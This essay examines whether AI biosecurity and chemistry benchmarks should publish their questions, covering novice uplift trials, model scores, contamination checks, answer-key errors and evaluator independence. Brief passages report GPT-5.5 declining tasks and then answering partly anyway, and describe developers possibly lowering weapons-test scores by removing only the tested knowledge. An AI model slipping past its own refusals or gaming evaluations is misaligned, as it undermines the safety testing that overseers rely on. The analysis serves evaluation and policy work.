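The risk of publishing test questions depends on how much they would raise the chance of an attack, given that attackers can already use papers, search engines and AI models. A question that looks alarming can add almost nothing if anyone can get an explanation of the same problem from a public chatbot.

No study seems to have directly measured how much published questions would help an attacker. To do so, researchers would have to give two groups of novices the internet and AI models, give only one group the benchmark's questions, and compare how far each got with the work. Even that would measure only the effect on skill, not on how many people would attempt an attack. Existing trials compare novices who have AI models with novices who don't. They are only indirect evidence about test questions, but they show how much written help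 improves beginners' work and how much of that help beginners already have.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus, using a benign one. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

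Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, though that difference could be chance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62.

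The trial was too small to settle much. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, senior author Joe Torres says the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background, while Luca Righetti, also a senior author, says it matters that any novices succeeded at all.

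If the models made little difference to who finished, a list of questions would probably make even less. A list can only point out a problem, while an AI model can also answer follow-up questions and look at a photograph of an experiment.

This reasoning doesn't extend to an answer key. According to Torres, the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", and the novices had trouble spotting the errors. The novices struggled most with assembling DNA, where the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Experts have checked the answers in a key, so it could be most useful where the models are unreliable. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests they often needed to see how to do something, and a written answer can't show that.

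The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It also used models that are more than a year old. Torres says newer ones seem less likely to produce plausible but wrong sequences, and his group planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference when novices only had to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants from non-science backgrounds, such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, each did longer computing tasks under just one of these conditions.

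With AI, novices' accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On VCT, SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it. On HPCT, its test on more dangerous pathogens, they scored 10.4 percent without AI and 41.3 percent with it. Novices with AI beat the average expert on both tests.

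One exception, a long virology task, is especially relevant to publication. Novices with AI scored 53.4 percent and those without it scored 58.2 percent, which is too close to count as a difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, pointing a beginner to the right public document can replace much of the help an AI model would have given, which is the worry about attention hazards. But no group did the task without the paper, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this is only weak evidence.

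Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own paper is an attention hazard, since people with little training could learn from it that AI can raise their scores to expert level. They published it because they thought that hiding the finding would obscure a fast-changing risk and slow the development of safeguards. They also gave only aggregate results and left out operational detail. Before Hong and colleagues published, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and authorised publication. These are good reasons to publish results, but not to publish the questions, which may contain the kind of detail that Zhang and colleagues left out.

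### What the models can already answer

The main argument that published questions would add little to an attacker's knowledge is that AI models score well on these tests without human help. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who had taken VCT or HPCT. The experts could use any resource except AI and colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and often answered only part of a test.

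| Who answered | VCT | HPCT |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1 percent | 10.4 percent |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7 percent | 41.3 percent |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2 percent | 31.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0 percent | 64.7 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54 percent | Above every expert |

The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, also scored about 60 percent on the test of routine molecular biology and 68 percent on World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's model reports, gives Claude Mythos Preview 57.4 percent on VCT. Hindustan Times puts the latest models at 55 to 61 percent. Different organisations ran these tests, so gaps of a few points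 don't mean much.

Textbook questions are easier still for AI models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1, a much older model, scored around 87 percent on WMDP, compared with an expert baseline of 60 percent.

SecureBio ran its tests of OpenAI's models with the company's biology filters switched off, so an attacker might get less help than the scores suggest. When SecureBio later checked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests. But SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave a partly correct answer anyway. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of the people using AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. An attacker can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

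Companies' own judgments, such as Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4.8, support the same conclusion. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found that Anthropic's judgment about its next threshold relied heavily on a few experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The novice trials and SecureBio's tests are all about biology, so there is much less evidence on how much chemistry questions would help an attacker.

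### What a published question could still add

Supporters of publication can argue that an attacker who has these models gains little from a list of questions. An attacker may not need the list to find the hard steps. SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5 and concluded that it might help experienced people identify a project's bottlenecks, though they thought its cautious answers about practical details would limit how much it could help novices.

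Biological attacks may also be rare because few people want to commit them, rather than because few know how. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If very few people with the skill to carry out an attack want to, most readers of a published benchmark pose no danger. But the rarity of attacks is less reassuring about people who want to cause harm and lack the skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that there are many such people and that AI will give them the skill.

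For novices, knowing what to ask may be as important as getting an answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to put to a model, and a benchmark is a collection of questions that experts thought worth asking. An attacker would probably come across published questions and could paste them into a chatbot one at a time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found online some of the questions they were being tested on, which came from two public benchmarks.

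The same study suggests that this help has limits. The novices had VCT's well-written questions and could use several leading models, but they scored only 27.7 percent. One of those models, o3, scored about 44 percent by itself in SecureBio's tests. A test question also describes somebody else's failed experiment, which may not resemble the attacker's own.

An answer key would help an attacker more than the questions would, and model scores give a rough idea of how much. GPT-5.5 got 48 percent of VCT wrong, or about 155 of its 322 questions, so the key would give an attacker answers to those questions that he couldn't reliably get from that model. For HPCT the figure is about 35 questions in 100. These are overestimates, because an answer that misses just one correct statement gets no credit, and the official answer may occasionally be wrong.

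Training a model on questions and answers can restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, as the retraining attacks on WMDP showed. Teaching a model something it never learned is much harder. Training on a few hundred questions probably wouldn't give it general laboratory skills, though it might make the model less likely to refuse.

### Which items carry the most risk

The risk depends partly on the kind of item. An agentic task, in which an AI model uses software to carry out several steps, can reveal different things from a multiple-choice question.

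| Kind of item | What the question alone could reveal | What the answer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook question, as in WMDP | Very little beyond a textbook | Very little, since models already score highly |
| Troubleshooting question, as in VCT | Where the work tends to go wrong | A checked solution, most useful where models fail |
| Agentic task, as in ABC-Bench | A goal and the tools for reaching it | A working solution, or a program that checks attempts automatically |
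| Open question with a full rubric, as in World-Class Biology | A problem that specialists consider important | A list of everything a correct answer must include |

A program that checks attempts is especially sensitive because someone could use it to train a model by trial and error without an expert to mark each attempt. A full rubric for a hazardous procedure can be just as sensitive.

A question's subject affects how much it would help an attacker, probably more than its format does. A complete rubric for a harmless experiment is safer to publish than a bare question about a dangerous one. A question also helps less if other sources already cover the step it asks about. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin but had not worked out how to release it effectively, and its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people when it could have killed far more. Another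 question about making the agent would have added little for such a group, but one about releasing it might have been dangerous. Transformer reports that most tests of biological risk concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen, and that researchers understand the operational side less well. Reviewers therefore can't judge a question's hazard from its difficulty alone.

### Weighing the benefit against the risk

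The choice can be written as a simple rule:

> Publish if B > Δp × H

Let B be the benefit of publishing the questions, Δp the increase in the probability of an attack due to publication, and H the harm an attack would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill a million people and that publishing a benchmark would save ten lives by improving safety research.

| Added probability of an attack | Expected deaths | Decision |
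|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Publish |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Break even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Withhold |

Raising the estimated probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand multiplies the expected harm by a hundred and reverses the decision. Two careful people could agree about the questions, the benefit and the harm, and still disagree about publication because they guessed different probabilities. Neither the novice trials nor the model scores can show whose guess is right.

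A larger trial wouldn't easily solve this. Suppose the chance of an attack without publication is one in a thousand (another invented number). If publication added one in ten thousand, that would be a 10 percent increase. If attacks became more likely in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory, researchers would need to detect a rise in the share of novices finishing the core tasks from 6.6 percent to about 7.3 percent. At the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance and 80 percent power), this would take about 23,000 people per group. If publication added only one in a million, the increase would be 0.1 percent, and detecting it would take more than 200 million people per group.

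People who are unsure of the probability can average over their guesses, but the highest guess tends to make up most of the result. Someone who gives the one-in-a-million figure a 90 percent chance and the one-in-ten-thousand figure a 10 percent chance would expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 deaths. That is just over the ten lives saved, so she would withhold the questions even though she thinks they are probably safe to publish. The benefit is uncertain too, and a small chance of a very large benefit, such as catching a faulty test before a dangerous model's release, would favor publishing.

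The rule should also compare full publication with sharing the questions only with vetted researchers. If restricted sharing would save eight of the ten lives, full publication would save only two more. Ignoring leaks, the break-even probability would then fall from one in 100,000 to one in 500,000. Full publication is easiest to defend for textbook questions and routine laboratory work, where the added probability is plausibly close to zero. It is hardest to defend for detailed rubrics on hazardous procedures, because vetted specialists can check those privately. Reasonable people can still disagree about publishing hazardous troubleshooting questions without their answers.

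Researchers could test part of that disagreement on a harmless subject by asking several hundred beginners to grow yeast. Everyone would have access to the internet and AI models, and half would also get the 100 yeast questions without the answers. Hong and colleagues found that counting intermediate steps revealed progress that final success rates missed, so this trial could count them too. It would show whether a list of questions helps a beginner who already has a chatbot, but it wouldn't estimate the chance of an attack.

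## Do published questions still measure what they were written to measure?

A set of questions about growing yeast would be no use to a terrorist, but its makers might still keep it secret to prevent contamination, in which questions enter training data and inflate later models' scores. Some evaluators give this reason even for keeping weapons tests secret. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its benchmarks include tests on chemical and biological weapons, but also one on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks.

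Inflated scores and hazard are separate reasons to keep questions secret, and they lead to different rules. A dangerous question should stay secret for as long as it is dangerous, perhaps permanently. If the only worry is inflated scores, a benchmark's makers can publish a question as soon as they stop using it.

### How a test wears out

Contamination doesn't usually require dishonesty, because people copy benchmark questions into papers, blog posts and code libraries, and developers train models on huge collections of web pages. A model that can search the web may also find the questions while taking the test, as a few human participants did in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

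A developer can also deliberately train a model to do well on a particular test. If the questions are secret, the developer can't train the model on them, but it can still write thousands of imitations from a public description of the test.

With weapons tests, though, a company is more likely to want a low score, since a high one may delay a release or require expensive safeguards. It could lower its score by removing only the knowledge that the public questions cover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to build open-weight models that had never learned dangerous biology, but a company could misuse their methods to lower its score. To choose which words to look for, they had an AI model list key terms from the 24,453 documents that WMDP's makers had collected for unlearning. Their filter went far beyond the test questions, removing more than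 8 percent of the documents from the main stage of training, but a company that only wanted a lower score could remove much less.

A test can saturate even if no model has seen the questions, because models improve until their scores are too close to distinguish them. The four models in Meta's report scored between 88 and 90 percent on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. A two-point difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error (the typical size of its random error), so chance could explain the ranking.

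Item response theory, a branch of statistics used to analyse exams, shows how quickly easy questions lose their value. In a common version of the theory, a question that a model gets right with probability P provides information in proportion to P × (1 − P). This peaks at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. At P = 0.98 it is about 0.02, so a tester would need about 13 such questions to learn as much as from one question at even odds. Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied the theory for RAND, a research institute, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), and found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Some hard tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks.

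Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all rapidly saturated. That seems too strong for VCT, where GPT-5.5 outscored every expert but still got nearly half of the questions wrong. SecureBio doesn't post VCT's questions openly, yet scores rose from about 44 percent for o3 to more than 50 percent for the leading models of 2026, so scores can rise even when questions aren't openly posted.

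| Problem | Does secrecy prevent it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Questions enter the training data by accident | Mostly, unless they leak | Filtering the data, writing new questions |
| A developer trains on the real questions | Yes, if the developer never receives them | Contracts, a holdout set |
| A developer trains on imitations | No | Other kinds of test, such as trials with people |
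| A developer removes only the knowledge tested | Partly, since it may still know the topics | A holdout set |
| Saturation | No | Harder questions |

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues describe an approach in which only a low score is strong evidence. Under that approach, overestimating the danger is the safer mistake, because a model that does badly even after seeing the answers probably is weak, and one that does well gets some extra testing. But a company with an alarming score on a public test could blame contamination, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise. That explanation would be less believable if the test were secret.

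### DualChem's held-out questions

Scale AI, which helped publish WMDP's questions in 2024, has taken the opposite approach with DualChem, a newer chemistry benchmark. It built the test under an agreement with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and announced it on 28 October 2026. Government specialists advised on its scope and categories. Chemists wrote 600 questions that could serve either legitimate research or misuse, and PhD-level reviewers checked them.

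*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50 percent and the best reached about 67 percent, so the test is some way from saturation. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent without AI and about 48 percent with it. Most trials of this kind have been about biology, so this result helps fill a gap. The models often recognised that a question might have a harmful use but usually answered it anyway.

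In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the company held the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular test rather than the subject. This is an argument about accuracy, and he gives no measurement of the effect. There might also be a safety argument, because a checked set of answers to dual-use chemistry questions could be an information hazard.

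Scale's announcement lists five areas of laboratory chemistry, explains how experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and gives the main findings. It also names a research paper and links to the models' results. It doesn't offer the questions or the answer key for download, and it includes no sample question. The closest thing to a sample is Sehwag's comment to FedScoop that a question might be about how to synthesise a protein.

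Scale asked models to rate how serious the dual-use risk was in various scenarios, and the models' ratings matched the experts' only weakly. The models may have poor judgement, or the experts' ratings may be debatable. Readers would need to see some of the scenarios to decide.

Fenkell also says it was important that models had never seen the test. Presumably none had at the start, but this gets harder to guarantee each time Scale tests a closed model, because the questions normally pass through the developer's servers.

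### Checking whether questions have leaked

SecureBio withholds answers and reports only overall scores on its private tests. It also puts canary strings in its tests and searches the web for leaked questions.

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for it and drop any document that contains it. A tester can also give a model the beginning of the string and ask for the rest. Nobody could guess the rest, so a model that completes it has almost certainly trained on something containing the string, though possibly only a web page that quoted it. A model that can't complete the string may still have seen the questions, either without memorising the string or in a copy that left it out.

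SecureBio regularly compares scores on its holdout set with scores on its shared tasks, which can catch leaks that canary strings miss. FutureHouse split LAB-Bench in a similar way, publishing most of the questions so that anyone can run them and keeping some private to check whether contamination has inflated the public scores.

The check needs more questions than one might expect. Suppose a model gets 62 percent on 300 shared questions and 50 percent on 60 holdout questions. The standard error of the difference is

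> SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. With these figures,

> SE = √(0.62 × 0.38/300 + 0.50 × 0.50/60) ≈ 0.070

The gap of 12 points is about 1.7 standard errors (0.12 / 0.070). Even if the model had never seen any of the questions, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9 percent of the time, so the result is suspicious but inconclusive. If the holdout set also had 300 questions and the scores were unchanged, the standard error would be about 0.040 and the gap would be about 3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand.

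Adding more shared questions would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small holdout set. Even with unlimited shared questions, the gap would be only about 1.9 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, the benchmark's makers would need about 240 holdout questions. That is almost as many as they would share, and questions are expensive when specialists write them.

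The two sets also have to be equally hard. The easiest way to ensure this is to write all the questions together and pick the holdout set at random. Otherwise, the makers can test older models whose training ended before the questions were written. If those models also do five points worse on the holdout set, only seven points of the gap are left to explain, or about one standard error. Some models will also probably raise false alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, one or two out of 30 models that weren't trained on the questions will probably fail by chance.

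WMDP withheld 122 sensitive biology questions, which could serve as something like a holdout set. Running today's leading models on them could help show whether the models' scores of 88 to 90 percent are inflated. With so few questions, the test could be expected to detect only a gap of about six points or more. The private questions also weren't chosen at random, so the result would have to be compared with that of an older model such as Zephyr-7B, which came out before WMDP.

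A holdout set can't reveal whether a model was trained on imitations of the published questions, because that training would raise its scores on both sets. Makers of tests on chemical and biological weapons should also check whether a model does much worse on the published questions than on the holdout set, since this may mean that only the tested knowledge was removed.

Benchmark developers can also limit contamination by writing questions about events after a model's training ended. Scale AI's *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the results of physics, biology and chemistry experiments, taken only from papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. The questions don't need to be secret, but this method stops working once developers train models on newer data. It also suits new discoveries better than the long-standing laboratory problems that many ChemBio benchmarks cover.

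### Faults that outside readers found

Publishing questions can also make a test more accurate, as happened with *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a general exam for AI models. It now has 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields. These include chemistry and biology, though the exam isn't a weapons test.

In July 2025 FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30 percent of the official answers and supported around 50 percent. The other 20 percent or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse had built the agent, so it had an interest in showing what the agent could do. The exam's makers later ran their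 own check and put the error rate at about 18 percent, which is still high.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links the errors to the original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The way the benchmark's makers chose questions probably added to the errors. They tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model got right (University of Sydney, 2026).

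Rejecting questions that models answer correctly can raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and models can answer 80 percent of the other 950. The makers reject those 760 questions and keep the other 190. They also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5 percent of the submissions to about 21 percent of the questions kept.

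The same thing could happen to a ChemBio benchmark whose makers keep dropping the questions that models get right. If a fifth of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 80 percent. In a test of weapons knowledge, scoring a model too low is more dangerous than scoring it too high, because a company may treat a low score as evidence that its model is safe.

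Other researchers have kept finding faults in the exam. *HLE-Verified* (February 2026) describes how experts checked its questions and repaired faulty ones. Later that year, another group closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions for a study of how AI models reason. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of them had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The group told the exam's organisers about these errors.

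O'Brien and colleagues found a different kind of fault in WMDP's biology questions. A model can answer some of them by a shortcut. For example, if the right answer is usually the longest and most detailed of the four, a model can pick it without knowing any biology. A tester can look for shortcuts by showing a model the options without the question. If the model still scores well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, the options contain clues to the answers.

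Shortcuts make it harder to tell whether unlearning has worked. If a model could guess a fifth of the answers from the options alone and picked at random on the rest, it would score 40 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions. If shortcuts were that common in WMDP, their model would score only ten points higher than one that knew no biology, compared with 25 points on a test without shortcuts.

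To deal with this, O'Brien and colleagues prepared two stricter versions of the test. One is a subset of the multiple-choice questions meant to resist shortcuts. The other uses a cloze format, in which the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. The four options never appear together, so the model can't compare them and pick the odd one out. O'Brien and colleagues could make these versions because WMDP's questions and answers were public.

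### Whether private reviewers could have caught the same faults

In principle, private reviewers could have found most of these faults. FutureHouse mainly compared official answers with published research, and an expert could do that under a confidentiality agreement if the makers paid for a few hours per question instead of a few minutes. The makers can test for shortcuts themselves, with even less work, by checking whether a model can pick the right answers from the options without seeing the questions.

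*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, checked its questions with a method that would work equally well on secret ones. It tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions and picked out the 20 that the fewest models answered correctly. These might simply have been hard, or they might have had bad wording, a second defensible answer or an error in the key. *BioEVAL* reviewed them and some of the easiest questions in two stages, then recalculated the models' scores without the questions that failed. This method would probably have caught the error in the yeast benchmark, since good models would have kept choosing "B and D".

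Makers can also record the source of each answer. Every item in *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, can be traced to its source paper, so a reviewer can check it quickly. This is harder for questions about tacit knowledge, whose answers often have no source except an expert's experience.

But private review depends on the makers' willingness to pay for it and act on the results. Expert reviewers checked Humanity's Last Exam, and at least two experts checked each WMDP question, but both tests still had faults. Experts who check whether an answer is right may not think to check whether a model could guess it. O'Brien and colleagues cared about guessing because they needed to know whether their filtered models really lacked the knowledge being tested. People who use a test for a new purpose are likely to notice faults that its makers weren't looking for, and a public test has more such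 users.

Developers who keep a benchmark private could get some of this benefit by paying an outside team to look for faults, with a reward for each fault confirmed. I expect this to catch wrong answers fairly well, but it would be worse at finding problems nobody had thought to look for.

### Publishing questions after they retire

Benchmark makers could also keep their current questions secret and publish them after writing replacements. MBCT, SecureBio's test of routine laboratory work, would be a good first candidate because its subject is relatively harmless. Once SecureBio had written a new version, it could publish the 200 questions that Reflection AI used to test Beam. Readers could then check whether the questions behind Beam's score of 48.5 percent were sound.

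The check would come too late to affect the release of Beam, but it could improve later decisions, because makers have more reason to get their questions right if they know readers will eventually see them. The published questions would also give developers examples to imitate, so the new version would need to differ from the old one in more than its details.

This works much less well for hazardous questions, which don't become safe when a benchmark stops using them. Ackerman and colleagues, for instance, chose tasks that should remain important to an attacker for at least five years. Retired questions would have to pass the same safety screening as any others.

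If a benchmark's makers retired and published only the questions that every model gets right, readers would probably think too well of the rest of the test. Those questions are the obvious ones to retire, since they no longer measure much and anyone can get the answers from a public model. But they are also the least likely to have errors in the answer key, because so many models agree with it. It would be fairer to draw questions at random, publish those that pass the safety screening and report how many did not.

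Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare over time, because the new set may be harder or easier than the old one. To correct for this, the makers could run the same models on both sets before publishing the old one. They would also need a steady supply of specialists. Replacing a third of a 300-question test each year would mean writing and reviewing 100 new questions, and it took 68 virologists to write the questions for VCT.

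## Can readers trust results from tests they cannot see?

While a benchmark's questions stay private, readers have to trust that the questions are relevant to making a weapon, that the official answers are correct, that the test is hard enough to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and that the tester ran it fairly. For example, readers couldn't have found the yeast benchmark's wrong official answer from the 70 percent score.

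An unfair run can be just as hard to spot. A company that wanted a low score could give its model too little time, deny it software that an attacker would have, or count refusals as wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 refused so many questions on SecureBio's pathogen test that its raw score would have been almost meaningless.

### What model reports let readers check

Some companies have given readers almost nothing to check. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed by early 2025. Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence saying it had found no meaningful uplift for malicious actors. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested with safeguards on or off. Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark is much better because it lists scores on named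 benchmarks.

Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but Bowen and colleagues point out that the company didn't say how often that version still refused to answer. If a model refuses a fifth of the questions, it can't score above 80 percent, even if it could answer all of them correctly. Publishing the refusal rate would solve this without revealing any questions.

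Reflection AI's report on Beam gives readers more information. Beam scored 48.5 percent on SecureBio's 200 questions about routine laboratory work, so readers can calculate a 95 percent margin of error of about ±7 points (1.96 × √(0.485 × 0.515 / 200) ≈ 0.069). Beam's lead over the expert reference score of 33 percent is therefore probably not due to chance. The test also isn't too easy, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about 60 percent.

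GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 60 percent also means that no more than about 40 percent of the official answers can be wrong, unless the model made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. That is a very loose limit, and readers can't narrow it much without the questions. The expert score doesn't help, because experts would do badly on either a hard test with a good answer key or an easier test with a bad one.

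Readers know that the test covers routine laboratory work, but not how many of its questions concern skills that someone making a weapon would need. It is easier to check whether Reflection AI ran the test fairly. Anyone can download Beam, so any organisation that has the test can run it again and compare the scores. With a closed model, outsiders need the company's permission to do this.

### What independent evaluators offer instead

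SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments that it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how SecureBio applies the standard:

- **Access.** It asks for a version of the model close to the one that customers will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received, and says so publicly if its access was too limited to judge something important.
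- **Money.** It discloses whether the developer helped to pay for an assessment, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and gives developers no control over its research.
- **Analysis.** It chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public reports. It also publishes corrections when it finds a mistake or changes its mind.
- **Redaction.** Developers can have confidential business information removed but not unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

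Readers can use that last statement to judge how much an omission matters. If an evaluator of the yeast model writes, "We removed the name of one organism, which does not affect our conclusions," a reader can safely ignore the gap. If the evaluator instead writes, "We removed the results for one category, which raised our estimate of the risk," the reader knows that the published scores look too reassuring, without learning anything about the category.

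SecureBio also has a written basis for deciding what is hazardous. It checks whether the material falls within the part of *BioTIER* that models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments. SecureBio wrote *BioTIER* itself, but descriptions of its themes are published, so critics can at least dispute specific points.

These rules work well for showing that a test was run fairly. They do much less to show that the questions are relevant and the answers correct, because SecureBio often tests models with questions it wrote itself. In those cases, it is independent of the AI company but not of the test. If SecureBio had written the yeast benchmark, it could have followed every rule above and still marked "B and D" wrong.

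A second organisation would have to check the questions to catch such a mistake. SecureBio already shares some of its tests with approved users, so it could ask outside virologists to review one and let them publish their findings on similar terms.

### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator can test a closed model before release only if the company allows it. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluators, but that both companies can limit evaluators' access and go without their evaluations. A Frontier Model Forum technical report (2025) says that its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to complement their own teams. A company could therefore invite the evaluators it expects to be lenient, and an evaluator that wanted to be invited again might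 soften its criticism without being asked.

SecureBio's answer is to disclose its access and funding and to publish its own report alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote its findings out of context. This is a good answer when a report appears, but SecureBio promises to publish only where it considers disclosure appropriate. When no report appears, readers can't tell whether no assessment took place, the findings were too sensitive, or the company withdrew. Evaluators could fix this by publishing a list of every assessment they begin and how it ended.

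Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first instalment. An evaluator paid from the fund could criticise one company without losing its only customer. But it would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone outside the industry decided who received the money.

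Governments could fund evaluators, but the American government's evaluator, CAISSI, is small. CAISSI, which is behind the DualChem agreement with Scale AI, receives $10 million a year. According to the Associated Press, that is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISSI had no permanent director in November 2026. Few other bodies have both the specialists to judge questions about weapons and the security to store those questions.

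A body without those specialists can still sign an attestation, so the wording matters. Here are two that somebody might sign for the yeast benchmark:

> We have received all 100 questions and the official answers.

Two yeast specialists answered 30 of the 100 questions, chosen at random, without seeing the official answers. They then compared their answers with the official ones and found no errors.

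A reader of the first sentence learns only that the questions exist. A reader of the second can work out that at most eight of the 100 official answers are likely to be wrong, at the 95 percent confidence level. Errors in those answers could then have changed the model's score by no more than about eight points. The specialists could publish the second sentence without revealing anything about yeast, and could write a similar one about a real ChemBio benchmark.

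Readers would learn even more if the specialists also reported how many questions they considered relevant to the threat. The specialists might disagree, but two conflicting counts would still be more informative than a statement that the test is "appropriate".

### What the law lets developers withhold

Laws on advanced AI require developers to publish safety documents but allow redactions. None of the three main sets of rules requires developers to publish their test questions.

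California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

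The redaction rule hardly affects test questions, because a developer can write the required summary without including any. It could matter more for thresholds and methods. For example, if a developer noted that it had removed a safety threshold to protect trade secrets, readers could at least ask why the threshold was a trade secret.

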